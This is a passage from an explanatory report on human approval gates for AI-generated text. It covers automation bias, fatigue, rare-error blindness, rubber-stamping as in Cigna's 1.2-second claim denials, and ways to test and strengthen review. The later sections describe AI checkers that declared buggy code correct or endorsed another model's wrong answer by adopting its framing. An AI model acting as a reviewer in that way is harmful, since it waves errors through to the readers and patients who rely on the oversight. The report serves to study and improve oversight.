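Expertise is more useful than suspicion because it can make reviewers less likely both to accept errors and to reject correct content. A specialist in emissions reporting would be more likely to catch a value that breaks the rules and to accept one that only looks wrong. Romeo and Conti find broad agreement that professional experience is the most important protection against automation bias. Kücking and colleagues studied 210 nurses and physicians and found that those trained in wound care were less likely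 to agree with false AI recommendations about wounds.

Two medical studies show how far this protection goes. In both, incorrect AI or automated advice sharply reduced accuracy:

| Readers | Accuracy without the wrong advice | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| Heart tracings: cardiology fellows | 85% | 42% |
| Heart tracings: other physicians | 86% | 27% |
| Mammograms: very experienced radiologists | 82% | 46% |
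| Mammograms: inexperienced radiologists | 80% | 20% |

The experts kept more of their accuracy but still lost about half of it. The tasks were single diagnoses from images and heart tracings, so the size of the drop may not apply to text. In the mammogram study, by Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced radiologists more often accepted an AI's wrong claim that a case was high-risk, but errors of omission were about equally common at every level of experience.

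## Fatigue, volume and rubber-stamping

The heart-tracing and mammogram studies show that even an expert can accept a wrong answer in a single review. At an approval gate, one person may review hundreds of drafts a week. They can miss an even larger share of errors because they have been reviewing for too long, errors are rare, or they have too little time for each draft.

### Long watches

People miss more signals as a long watch goes on, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals late in their shifts. His volunteers watched a pointer step around a blank clock face for two hours and responded whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour, about 26% in the second, and only slightly more after that. In many later experiments, the decline was complete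 within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15 minutes.

These figures probably overstate the problem for someone reading a draft, because a false sentence stays on the page, unlike a double jump, which is over in a moment. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes the same distinction between the fleeting signals in vigilance experiments and screening images, which remain visible until the viewer moves on. Reviewers also choose when to pause, and each new document slightly changes the task. Mackworth's work is a good reason to expect some decline over a long run of similar drafts, but it can't establish how many minutes of reviewing are too many for an editor.

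### Rare errors

The prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer, has more bearing on review. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent pictures of objects. People missed about 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and about 30% when only 1% did.

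Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity changed how much evidence people needed before reporting a target by an average of 1.8 standard deviations. This is a very large effect, though the true figure may be smaller, since the smallest studies tended to report the most extreme results. Rarity did not measurably change how well people could tell a target from its surroundings. Expertise made no significant difference, and earlier studies had found the low-prevalence effect in both radiologists and airport screeners.

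The rarity of each kind of error matters, as well as the rarity of errors overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a study by Mitroff and Biggs of a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Similarly, a reviewer who corrects awkward wording all day may still miss an invented drug interaction that appears once a year.

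Search images stay on the screen, so these experiments resemble reading more than Mackworth's clock does. But a reviewer can't recognize a false income limit by sight, as a baggage screener can recognize a knife, and has to open the source to check it. In text review, the effect would probably be that reviewers look up fewer sources after a long run of correct drafts.

In the closest test, which used emails, Sawyer and Hancock's *Hacking The Human* found that accuracy fell more and more steeply as malicious messages became rarer, following a logarithmic curve. According to the security company Kaspersky, they tested 33 students, and 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails had malware in the attachment. The sample was small, and a harmful attachment is a simpler target than a misleading paragraph.

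Some evidence suggests that the effect is weaker outside the laboratory. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that many misses were hasty responses, which people corrected when given the chance. That would help a reviewer who can reopen a draft. However, in three later experiments with realistic X-ray images of luggage, letting people correct their responses did not eliminate the effect.

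Caruso and colleagues also found a larger effect when people learned after every image whether they had been right. Reviewers seldom get such feedback, so laboratory studies may overstate how often they miss errors. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people even do the opposite and start to count milder cases as targets. An editor who rarely sees a false claim might then start objecting to harmless phrasing, which wastes time but does not cause errors to be published.

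### How a better generator can weaken its reviewer

If people miss more errors when errors are rare, improving the generator can lead reviewers to catch a smaller share of its errors. Patrick Hall of the George Washington University School of Business describes this problem in American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*. He thinks the risk is greatest with models that are usually right, because a reviewer who finds nothing wrong day after day will "tune out".

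Suppose a reviewer reads 1,000 drafts a week, 100 of which contain an error, and catches 80% of the faulty drafts. The other 20 are published. If a new model reduces the number of faulty drafts to 20 a week, the reviewer would miss four at the same catch rate, but eight if the rate dropped to 60%.

| Invented figures, per week | Old model | New model | New model, triple output |
|---|---|---|---|
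| Drafts | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Faulty drafts | 100 | 20 | 60 |
| Catch rate | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| Errors caught | 80 | 12 | 36 |
| Errors released | 20 | 8 | 24 |

The public is still better off with the new model as long as output stays the same. Wolfe's results imply the same pattern, with about 35 misses per 1,000 images when half contain a tool and about three when 1% do. But if the organisation trusts the improved drafts enough to triple its output, it releases more errors than it did with the old model. It may also start using the model for riskier content, assuming the reviewer still catches 80% of errors.

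Review also starts to look like a poor use of time. At ten minutes a draft, the reviewer spent about two hours per error caught with the old model and spends about 14 with the new one. Hall expects companies to remove people from the process over time to save money, and they could cite a figure like this to justify it. But the errors that remain may be the most harmful, so hours per error is a bad basis for deciding whether to keep human review.

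In a Wolters Kluwer survey of 230 US bank professionals, reported by American Banker, 34% chose automation bias as the human factor that most threatens their AI safety framework, ahead of misaligned incentives and lack of skills. The survey recorded their concerns and did not measure how often reviewers miss errors.

### Half the minutes, less than half the checking

Arithmetic alone can explain the time pressure on reviewers. If four reviewers each have six hours a day for review, they have a total of 1,440 minutes. With 96 drafts a day, each draft gets 15 minutes. If the number of drafts doubles and the staff stays the same, each draft gets 7.5 minutes.

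The time for checking falls by more than half, because some of the work takes the same time however hurried the reviewer is. If opening the draft and its sources and recording the decision takes three minutes, the reviewer has 12 minutes left for checking before the increase and 4.5 after it. At three minutes per claim, the reviewer can check an average of four claims per draft before the increase and one and a half after it.

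Now suppose each draft makes ten claims, one claim in 50 is wrong, and reviewers can't tell in advance which ones to check.

| Invented figures, per day | 96 drafts | 192 drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per draft | 15 | 7.5 |
| Share of claims checked | 40% | 15% |
| Wrong claims written | 19.2 | 38.4 |
| Wrong claims caught | 7.7 | 5.8 |
| Wrong claims released | 11.5 | 32.6 |

Doubling the output nearly triples the number of errors released. Twice as many errors reach the reviewers, who catch fewer than before because they spend more of the day opening and closing files.

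Reviewers could keep giving each draft 15 minutes, but 96 drafts a day would then go unreviewed, and the backlog would reach 1,920 after 20 working days. The organisation would then have to hire more reviewers, publish less, or let some drafts skip review.

### A software company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a mid-sized business software company that faced this choice. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told the engineers to double their output with AI within a year. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. A pull request is a proposed code change, which colleagues usually review before someone merges it into the main version of the program.

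By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The company's total volume had grown 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
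| With an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

Human review became rarer, and the share of human-reviewed pull requests with no written comment rose from about 56% to about 69%. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without commenting.

Yet the quality measures did not worsen. He et al. describe the merge rate as essentially flat, and the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This counts against the claim that review collapses under volume. If reviewers had previously been stopping many serious faults and then started letting them through, reverts and bug fixes should have become more common.

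The drop in the merge rate from 91% to 85% is also evidence against blanket approval, which would have raised the rate, although developers may have abandoned some of the changes themselves. Changes labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer from first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month, so reviewers were not approving them automatically.

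The steady revert rate has other possible explanations. Automated reviewers may have caught what people missed, or the AI tools may have improved enough to offset weaker review. The revert rate also counts only the faults that someone noticed and chose to undo. The researchers conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, but they can't rule out slower damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain.

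*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations. The share of AI-assisted pull requests that received a human review was typically 8.1 percentage points lower than for other pull requests, but weighting the figures by contributor removed the gap. Human comments per thousand lines of code fell for both kinds of pull request. Overloaded reviewers may be paying less attention to all code, including what people write themselves. Alternatively, AI may only be making code longer, which lowers the rate even if the number of comments stays the same.

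*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of the merged open-source pull requests that people had written with AI received no review or comment from anyone but their author. AI-assisted changes from contributors with little ownership of the code were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, though one would expect these contributors' work to get the closest look. By contrast, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from AI agents merged faster than human ones on average, but those from four of the five agents studied drew more comments. The agents' changes may have been smaller or better defined, so fast approval alone isn't evidence of careless review.

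It is doubtful how far any of this applies to published text, because code has safeguards that text lacks. Developers can run automated tests before anyone reads a change, and they often notice a bad change because it crashes the program. They can then revert it, usually within minutes. A test suite can't show whether a quotation in a news article is real, and a wrong dose in a leaflet doesn't trigger an error message. The software company could rely on thinner human review partly because that review was one of several checks, whereas at many approval gates for text the reviewer is the only check.

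### Signs of rubber-stamping

Rubber-stamping means approving content without examining its substance. Nobody can observe whether a reviewer is thinking, so an organisation needs signs it can record.

| Sign in the log | What should arouse suspicion | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per item | Approval in less time than it takes to read the draft | The reviewer had read it earlier, or only one line was new |
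| Approval rate | Every draft approved for months | The drafts were good |
| Edit rate | No edits, or only changes of wording | The drafts needed none |
| Agreement between reviewers | Two people who review the same drafts hold different ones | The rules are vague |

A very short review time is the most useful sign of rubber-stamping. Someone who reads 240 words a minute needs two and a half minutes to read a 600-word draft, before checking anything. If the log shows approval after 20 seconds, the reviewer almost certainly didn't read it. A long review time is much weaker evidence that the reviewer did read it, since the draft may have been open on the screen while they did something else.

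A high approval rate alone proves nothing, because it depends on the drafts as well as on the reviewer. It equals

1 − (p × s) − ((1 − p) × f)

where p and s are again the share of faulty drafts and the catch rate, and f is the share of sound drafts that the reviewer holds by mistake. If 2% of drafts are faulty, a reviewer who catches 90% of them and never holds a sound one approves 98.2%. A colleague who reads nothing and holds 1.8% of the drafts at random, to look busy, also approves 98.2%. Even a perfect record can be honest. The careful reviewer has about a 16% chance of approving 100 drafts in a row.

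The edit rate has a similar weakness because people can edit a faulty draft and still leave the error in it, as they did in Biro's experiment. Recording what reviewers change is therefore more informative than recording how often they make changes. A reviewer who has made many punctuation edits in a year but never changed a figure is probably only proofreading.

Measuring agreement requires a second person to review some of the same drafts independently. Suppose each reviewer holds five drafts out of 100. Two reviewers who choose at random will still agree on about 90 drafts, because both approve nearly everything. Two who read carefully and hold four of the same five will agree on 98. The pairs have similar raw agreement, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0 for the first and about 0.79 for the second. Neither measure detects shared mistakes, because two reviewers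 who both believe a fluent but false draft will still agree.

Together, these signs can identify reviewers whose work needs a closer look. Testing whether a reviewer would notice an error requires a draft known to contain one.

### 1.2 seconds per denial

The best-documented case with timing data concerns payment decisions in American health insurance, not publication. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum obtained internal records of PxDx, a system used by Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers. An algorithm compared each claim with a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for each diagnosis. When a claim didn't match, a company doctor signed the denial.

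Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in those two months, which would have taken about 40 hours at the average pace. A former Cigna doctor said "we literally click and submit" and that signing 50 at a time took ten seconds.

Laws and regulations in many states require a doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. The log is close to proof that Cigna's doctors did not do this, because nobody can even open a patient's file in 1.2 seconds. Maryland's insurance regulator wrote that doctors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would find it difficult to comply with the state's rules. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without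 examining them. It said the system sped up payment for certain routine screenings, and that the reviews denied no one care because they took place after treatment.

Cigna's review times don't show how many denials were wrong. One patient, a physician, appealed when Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, but seven months after the test an outside reviewer found it medically necessary, and Cigna paid. Few patients take a denial to outside review, and Cigna estimated that only 5% would appeal. An organisation that judges its reviewers by the number of complaints can therefore miss most of their mistakes.

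PxDx used a fixed list, not generative AI, and each error affected one patient instead of a whole readership. It is still relevant to approval gates because the software let doctors sign off cases in batches, and the company's monthly scorecard showed how many each had cleared.

Less extreme targets can also limit how closely people review. A follow-up article reposted by PNHP, a physicians' group that campaigns for national health insurance, describes Cigna dashboards from early 2022 that listed four minutes for a prior authorisation, the advance approval of an expensive treatment. Most drug requests were to take two to five minutes. Day, one of the article's sources, recalled medical directors complaining that they couldn't do a good job in four minutes. A doctor can read part of a file in that time, so the logged time would look reasonable even if the review was too shallow to find much.

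### Who gets the blame

A rule may do harm if reviewers can't do what it requires. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, makes this argument about governments that use algorithms to make decisions in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He surveyed 40 policies that call for human oversight and found that they rest on the untested assumption that people can provide it.

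The evidence suggests to Green that people are unable to perform the oversight expected of them. Even so, the promise of a human overseer makes a flawed system seem safe enough for an agency to adopt when it might otherwise have rejected it. When the system causes harm, the overseer is the obvious person to blame because they had the formal power to stop it, while the agency and the vendor can, in Green's words, "shirk accountability". Green and Kak (2021) add in *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* that governments bought many of these algorithms to make up for human weaknesses and now ask humans to make up for the algorithms' weaknesses. Workload makes oversight harder, since overseers have many cases and a tight schedule, as Green observes in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

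The point about legitimacy applies to California's law on patient messages and the EU's rule on public-interest text, because a poor review that passes for a real one can replace an AI label.

The point about blame fits less well here, because FINRA, the British drug code and FDA all hold the company responsible for what it issues, whoever signed it. Inside the company, though, the record shows the reviewer's name and may not show that of the manager who doubled the workload. Green was also writing about decisions such as risk scores, where an overseer often has no way of knowing the right answer, whereas a reviewer with enough time can usually compare a draft with a source.

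Defenders of sign-off reply that a named person takes more care. Hall thinks people can stay attentive if they feel the AI is helping them with their own work and that the critical sign-off is theirs. Ryan Hildebrand, chief innovation officer at Bankwell Bank, also wants accountable people in the process, and thinks the main danger is managers handing over judgements for which they remain answerable. Both views are professional opinions rather than measured results.

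Experiments on accountability have had mixed results. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that people in a simulated flight task showed less automation bias when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In the more recent hiring experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, stressing responsibility had no significant effect. Neither experiment involved reviewing text or had real professional stakes.

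Accountability can improve a review only if the reviewer has some control over how it is done. A doctor who must certify a leaflet and can refuse to be rushed has both a reason to read it closely and the time to do so. In the example of the doubled workload, each reviewer has 4.5 minutes to check ten claims, and having to sign the draft doesn't give them any more time. A conscientious reviewer could hold every draft they hadn't finished checking, but they would be penalised if the company measures reviewers by drafts cleared.

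Green proposes that institutions bear the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review and approve that case. A private publisher has no equivalent of this public approval, but it could provide the evidence by measuring what its reviewers catch before it relies on their approvals.

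## Testing a gate and making it stronger

An organisation can estimate its reviewers' catch rate by putting seeded errors (deliberate mistakes that it keeps a record of) into the review queue and counting how many the reviewers find. It can also estimate how many errors remain after review by auditing a random sample of published texts. It can then combine the two results to estimate how many drafts were faulty before review.

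### Seeded errors

Suppose an editor copies 40 AI-generated drafts, changes one fact in each copy and mixes the copies into a month's queue. If the reviewers find and correct 28 of the errors, the estimated catch rate is 70%. With only 40 errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 82%, so the gate might miss anywhere from about 18% to 45% of such errors. With 400 errors and the same catch rate, the interval would narrow to about 65% to 74%.

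These intervals assume that each error is an independent trial. If the editor puts five errors into each of eight drafts, a reviewer who skims one draft may miss all five. In the worst case, the 40 errors would count as only eight trials, with an interval of roughly 37% to 90%. Kwon (2026) had this problem in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, which tested AI code review three times on each of eight cases. One method found the planted defect in 22 of 24 runs and another in 14. The difference was statistically significant if all 24 runs were treated as independent (p = 0.017), but not after a correction for the repeats (p = 0.0625).

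The result can also depend on which errors are seeded. The participants in Beck's experiment caught 82% of the misspelt values and 31% of those that broke a rule, so a tester who seeded only one kind could have reported either figure for the same people. Seeds should therefore match the mix of errors found in audits, complaints and reviewers' corrections. They should also include deletions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI reviewers. The seven errors that none of them found were all pieces of missing information.

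Planted errors are often easier to spot than natural ones because they disturb the text around them. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), human raters judged that 34% of a sample of 50 planted contradictions did not flow coherently from the neighbouring sentences. The AI review systems in that study did worse on real mistakes than on planted ones. A planted error may also turn out not to be an error. *Tampered ML* (2026) describes a useful safeguard. A specialist sees the original and altered versions side by side and picks the sounder one, and only then learns what the change was and judges whether it was a fair and consequential flaw.

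### Audits of published texts

If an auditor re-checks 300 published texts at random and finds no errors, the true share of faulty texts could still be as high as about 1%. If 1% of all texts were faulty, a random sample of 300 would contain no faulty ones only about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). As a rule of thumb, when an audit of n texts finds no errors, the upper 95% confidence limit on the share of faulty texts is about 3/n. A clean audit of 30 texts therefore rules out only rates above roughly 10%.

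Auditors miss errors too. If an auditor catches 80% of errors and finds none in 300 texts, the upper limit on the error rate rises from 1% to 1.25%. The audit also needs a separate sample for each review tier, because finding no errors in a sample of mostly office notices gives no assurance about drug doses.

Dividing the share of published texts that contain errors by the share of errors that reviewers miss gives the share of drafts that were faulty before review. If 3% of published texts contain an error and reviewers catch 70% of errors, then 10% of drafts were faulty (3% ÷ 0.3). FINRA's figures leave this share open, but the same calculation could supply it. If seeding showed that principals catch 70% of faulty drafts, the 10% noncompliance rate in material filed after use would mean that about a third of those drafts were faulty before review.

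### False threats at airports

Airports have by far the most experience with seeding. Their X-ray machines project stored images of guns, knives and bombs into pictures of passengers' bags and record whether the security screener reports them. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these projections, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system was set to put a false threat into 2.9% of bags.

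The researchers compared these scores with covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who found more projected threats also found more real ones. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on projected threats had nearly 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test. But screeners found only 79% of the smuggled items, a lower share than they found of the projected ones. Seeding at this airport was therefore a good way to compare screeners or follow them over time, but it overstated how many real threats they would catch.

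Artificial-looking images may explain part of the gap. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 projected threats. About a third had a visible flaw or appeared in an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of the threats projected onto loose items in a tray but 8% of those projected into bags. The equivalent in text would be an error that no model would make, or one that makes a passage no longer fit the next sentence.

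Scoring an individual reliably takes many trials. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 projections per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. That is enough for a first indication, but they recommend at least 0.8 for scores that affect someone's job, and reaching 0.8 took 214 projections on average. A reviewer who reads 200 drafts a week, of which one in 50 is seeded, would take a little over a year to see 214 seeded drafts. Most organisations can therefore use seeding to judge the gate as a whole much sooner than to judge one reviewer.

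No comparable record appears to exist for text. Biro's simulation was in effect a seeding test with four errors per physician. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in some of an AI's assessments of teaching videos, and experts then checked the assessments. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and disagreed with 10% of the correct assessments.

#### Keeping seeds out of print

An airport screener who reports a threat learns at once whether it was a projection, and must then re-examine the bag without the projected image. An approval gate can copy this procedure. The tester makes a seeded copy of a draft and gives it an identifier that the publishing system blocks, whatever the reviewer decides. After the decision, the software reveals the seed, deletes the copy and returns the original draft to the queue for review. At the end of each day, someone other than the tester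 should confirm that the number of seeds withdrawn equals the number planted.

Programs that use the text for translation, a newsletter or a search index should read only from the store of released texts. Otherwise, they may pick up a planted error before it is deleted. After the deletion, the draft must also return to the queue, because a reviewer who has just found a planted error may assume that the rest of the draft is sound.

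#### Whether seeds keep reviewers alert

Seeding might also improve review by making errors less rare. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had people search for a T or an O among similar letters. In one experiment, people found 68% of the rare targets in an ordinary session and 76% in a session with added trials that always contained a target. But in another, when every added target was a T, people became no better at finding an O. So a publisher that seeds only wrong figures should not expect its reviewers to notice more invented quotations.

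The gain can also come with more false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) added known targets to a simulated screening task, raising the share of images with targets from 4% to 44%. People found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms, and the researchers found no convincing evidence that people told the two apart better than under the usual system of two readers. Seeding at a few per cent is well worth the effort as a measurement, but seeding heavily enough to change how people read would use a large share of the reviewing hours.

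### Changing what the reviewer sees and does

**Source links** from each claim to the supporting passage reduce the time reviewers spend searching. If links cut the time per claim from three minutes to one, the officer with the heating grant page could check 30 claims instead of 10 in half an hour.

The best evidence for links comes from a Google DeepMind study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), in which online workers judged whether sentences from Google's Gemini model were accurate. An AI fact-checker had already searched the web for evidence on each sentence. Different groups of workers saw different parts of its output, and the researchers compared the groups on 280 sentences about which the fact-checker had low confidence.

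| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI output | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with the AI's reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly below 61.5% |

Quoted evidence on its own was the only form of help that improved accuracy when the AI was right without reducing it when the AI was wrong. A gate should therefore show the reviewer the source passage before, or instead of, a green tick marking the claim as correct.

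In a later round, practice had made people from the same pool much better at the task without help, and showing them evidence no longer made a significant difference. Showing them the full output, including the verdict and the AI's confidence, made them less accurate than people working alone. An organisation that tests a review tool only in its first week of use may therefore get a misleadingly good result.

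Links to source passages cost money to build, and they can falsely reassure reviewers if the model picks a passage that is on the right subject but does not support the claim. They also don't help reviewers notice a warning that the draft leaves out.

**Checklists.** A checklist can prompt the reviewer to look for something that isn't on the page, such as the landlord's consent in the grant example. But Beck's experiment suggests that displaying the rules is not enough. Questions that the reviewer can answer only by looking, such as "Which passage shows that this figure covers the whole company?", would probably work better, though Beck and colleagues did not test a checklist. Answering them takes a minute or two per draft. Someone also has to remove old questions, because a reviewer who must tick 30 boxes will soon tick them without reading.

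Reviewers can avoid anchoring on a model's answer by writing down their own before they see it. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which making people decide before they saw an AI's advice reduced their over-reliance on it. For example, a nurse might read a patient's message and write "chest pain, needs a call today" before opening the AI's draft reply.

Withholding the AI's answer may go too far. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), one group saw a model's two best answers, while another got AI help with parts of each problem but never saw its answers. The first group was 25 percentage points more accurate when the model was right, and the groups did not differ significantly when it was wrong. The experts in *EduPanel* revised only 17% of their ratings where the AI was right and 21% where it was wrong, so people who have already committed to a judgment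 may ignore good advice as readily as bad. For an approval gate, the best compromise is probably to have the reviewer write a short note on the one or two most important points. This takes less than a minute, whereas writing an independent draft would cancel the time saved by using AI.

### Hours, volume and freedom to reject

**Session length.** European rules let airport screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time. Buser (2023) tested that limit in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*. In a laboratory, screeners kept up their performance for an hour, and those who took a break every 20 minutes did no better. In a four-month study at an airport, the hit rate fell over time only when screeners had to inspect many images a minute. Buser suggests that airports could consider sessions of 30 to 40 minutes. A newsletter from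 the Swiss aviation security research centre CASRA (2018) also reports a decline after ten minutes when workload was high.

Evidence from hospitals supports the same conclusion. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) followed 360 experts who read mammograms from more than a million women. The readers chose their own pace and breaks. Their cancer detection rate did not fall over 200 consecutive cases, which took most of them more than two hours. The share of women they called back for further tests fell from 4.7% at the start to 3.2% by the end.

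Neither group was reading text, whereas a reviewer has to follow an argument and open sources. Still, the results are a reason to let experts choose their own breaks and to worry more about how fast they work than how long. A compulsory break every 20 minutes would disrupt someone in the middle of a long report.

A cap on daily volume sets the pace of review directly. In the example of the doubled workload, a limit of 24 drafts a day for each reviewer would have kept every review at 15 minutes and made the other drafts wait. Raising the cap should require the same approval as lowering the standard of review, because it has the same effect. This remedy has the largest drawback, since it gives up some of the speed the organisation adopted AI to gain. The evidence for it is mostly indirect, from the arithmetic of checking time and the airport results on workload.

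Buser and colleagues describe airport screeners who rotated between positions at the checkpoint about every 20 minutes. Leigh Coney, a consultant quoted in American Banker, recommends rotating AI reviews among teams and occasionally bringing in outside experts, because familiarity with a system breeds complacency. This is advice rather than a test result. Airport screeners can search any bag, but an editor who moves from drug leaflets to tax guidance loses the subject expertise that protects against automation bias. Rotating reviewers between kinds of work on the same subject, such as approving drafts and auditing published ones, is safer.

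**Authority to reject.** A reviewer who suspects an error is more likely to act on it if holding the draft takes no more effort than approving it and does no more harm to their standing. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, told American Banker that people rewarded for speed will probably defer to the AI. An organisation can make rejection easier by leaving approval counts out of performance reviews, letting a reviewer hold a draft with one click, and having someone else write up the reason if necessary. A manager who overrules the reviewer should sign the release personally. None of the studies tested such rules at an approval gate. The rules will cause some needless delay, which an organisation can measure by checking a sample of held drafts.

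### A second reviewer

If drafts contain 50 errors and one reviewer catches 70% of them, 15 remain. A second reviewer who also catches 70%, and whose misses are unrelated to the first reviewer's, reduces that to 4.5. A second reviewer who misses the same errors leaves all 15. The value of a second reviewer therefore depends on their catch rate for the errors the first reviewer missed, rather than their catch rate for all errors.

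| Share of the remaining 15 errors that the second reviewer catches | Errors published |
|---|---|
| 70% (independent misses) | 4.5 |
| 30% (some shared misses) | 10.5 |
| 0% (the same misses) | 15 |

Laboratory results on adding a second reviewer are mixed. Chen and Howe cite work by Wolfe's group in which a second searcher tended to miss the same rare targets as the first, but Becker and colleagues mention an experiment in which double reading helped. Results for text are somewhat encouraging. When Jain and colleagues took the majority verdict of the people who had judged each sentence, accuracy rose from 75.1% to 80.6%. That required an average of 5.5 people per sentence, which few publishers could afford.

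The second reviewer should not see the first one's comments or decision, and should have different knowledge, so that the errors each one misses are as independent as possible. A pharmacist and a plain-language editor, for example, will probably overlook different things. Both should also know that their own results count, so that neither leaves the work to the other.

The overlap between two separate reviews gives a rough estimate of what both missed. If each reviewer finds 20 errors and 16 are the same, the estimated total is 20 × 20 ÷ 16 = 25. Together they have found 24 different errors, so about one remains. The estimate is too low if the reviewers tend to miss the same errors. If both find the same 20 errors, the estimated total is 20, even if there are actually 50.

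In the invented example of tiered review, a second expert reading of all 100 high-risk drafts would take another 50 hours. If it were independent of the first reading, it would prevent 90 units of expected loss, or 1.8 per hour, compared with about 0.19 per hour spent on low-risk drafts. Ignoring misrouting, the second reading is the better use of time if it catches more than about 9% of what the first reader missed.

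### An AI check before the human one

Software can check a draft and flag suspected errors before a person sees it. Pharmaphorum's *Accelerating the content lifecycle*, written from the vendor's side, reports that Moderna has begun using Veeva's software for promotional material. One of Veeva's tools scans material against editorial and compliance guidelines before submission. A Moderna director describes the aim as "an almost touch-free review process", although the article says reviewers keep final accountability.

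Catch rates vary widely. Litvak's AI reviewers individually found between 30 and 71 of the 100 planted errors, and together they found 93. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), one external system found 53% of the numerical errors planted in astrophysics papers but only 9% of the faulty citations. AITHENA's 95% for drug promotion is higher than any of these, but it comes from an unpublished test by the seller.

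Access to sources can matter more than the choice of model. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 drafts about company accounts, some with one wrong figure, and a tool for looking up single lines in the original statements. With one lookup, the model caught a third of the errors, and with nine it caught them all. The task was narrow, but the result supports adding more lookups before adding a review by a second model.

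False alarms are the main burden of running a gate. Litvak didn't measure them, so the 93 may have come with many mistaken objections, and combining several checkers also combines their false alarms. In a survey of software developers, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 54% said that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time. Respondents also complained that the comments were too long or too numerous.

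#### Errors that the checker shares with the generator

A checker that resembles the generator may accept the same false statements. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted one bug in each of several short programs and had them reviewed by a model from the same family as the one that wrote the code. Detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how much unstated knowledge of the subject was needed to spot the bug. In all five runs on one program, the reviewer raised an issue other than the planted bug and declared the code correct. Adding models from other companies did not eliminate this variation, so using a checker from a different vendor does not solve the problem if none of the models has the necessary knowledge. Stating the requirement is more promising.

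A checker can also adopt the draft's framing of a problem. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examined cases in which an AI critic endorsed another model's wrong answer. In at least 85% of them, the critic had accepted the other model's framing instead of checking it. Giving the checker the sources and the list of required content before the draft might reduce this, much as forming their own judgement first does for people.

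AI reviewers also raise the same points as one another more often than human reviewers do. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared reviews of papers in the *Nature* family of journals. Two AI reviewers overlapped in 21% of the points they raised, and two human reviewers in 3%. People differ in what they choose to comment on as well as in which errors they find, so the gap doesn't translate directly into rates of catching errors. Still, it suggests that a person adds more to an AI check than another AI would.

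#### Reviewers who relax

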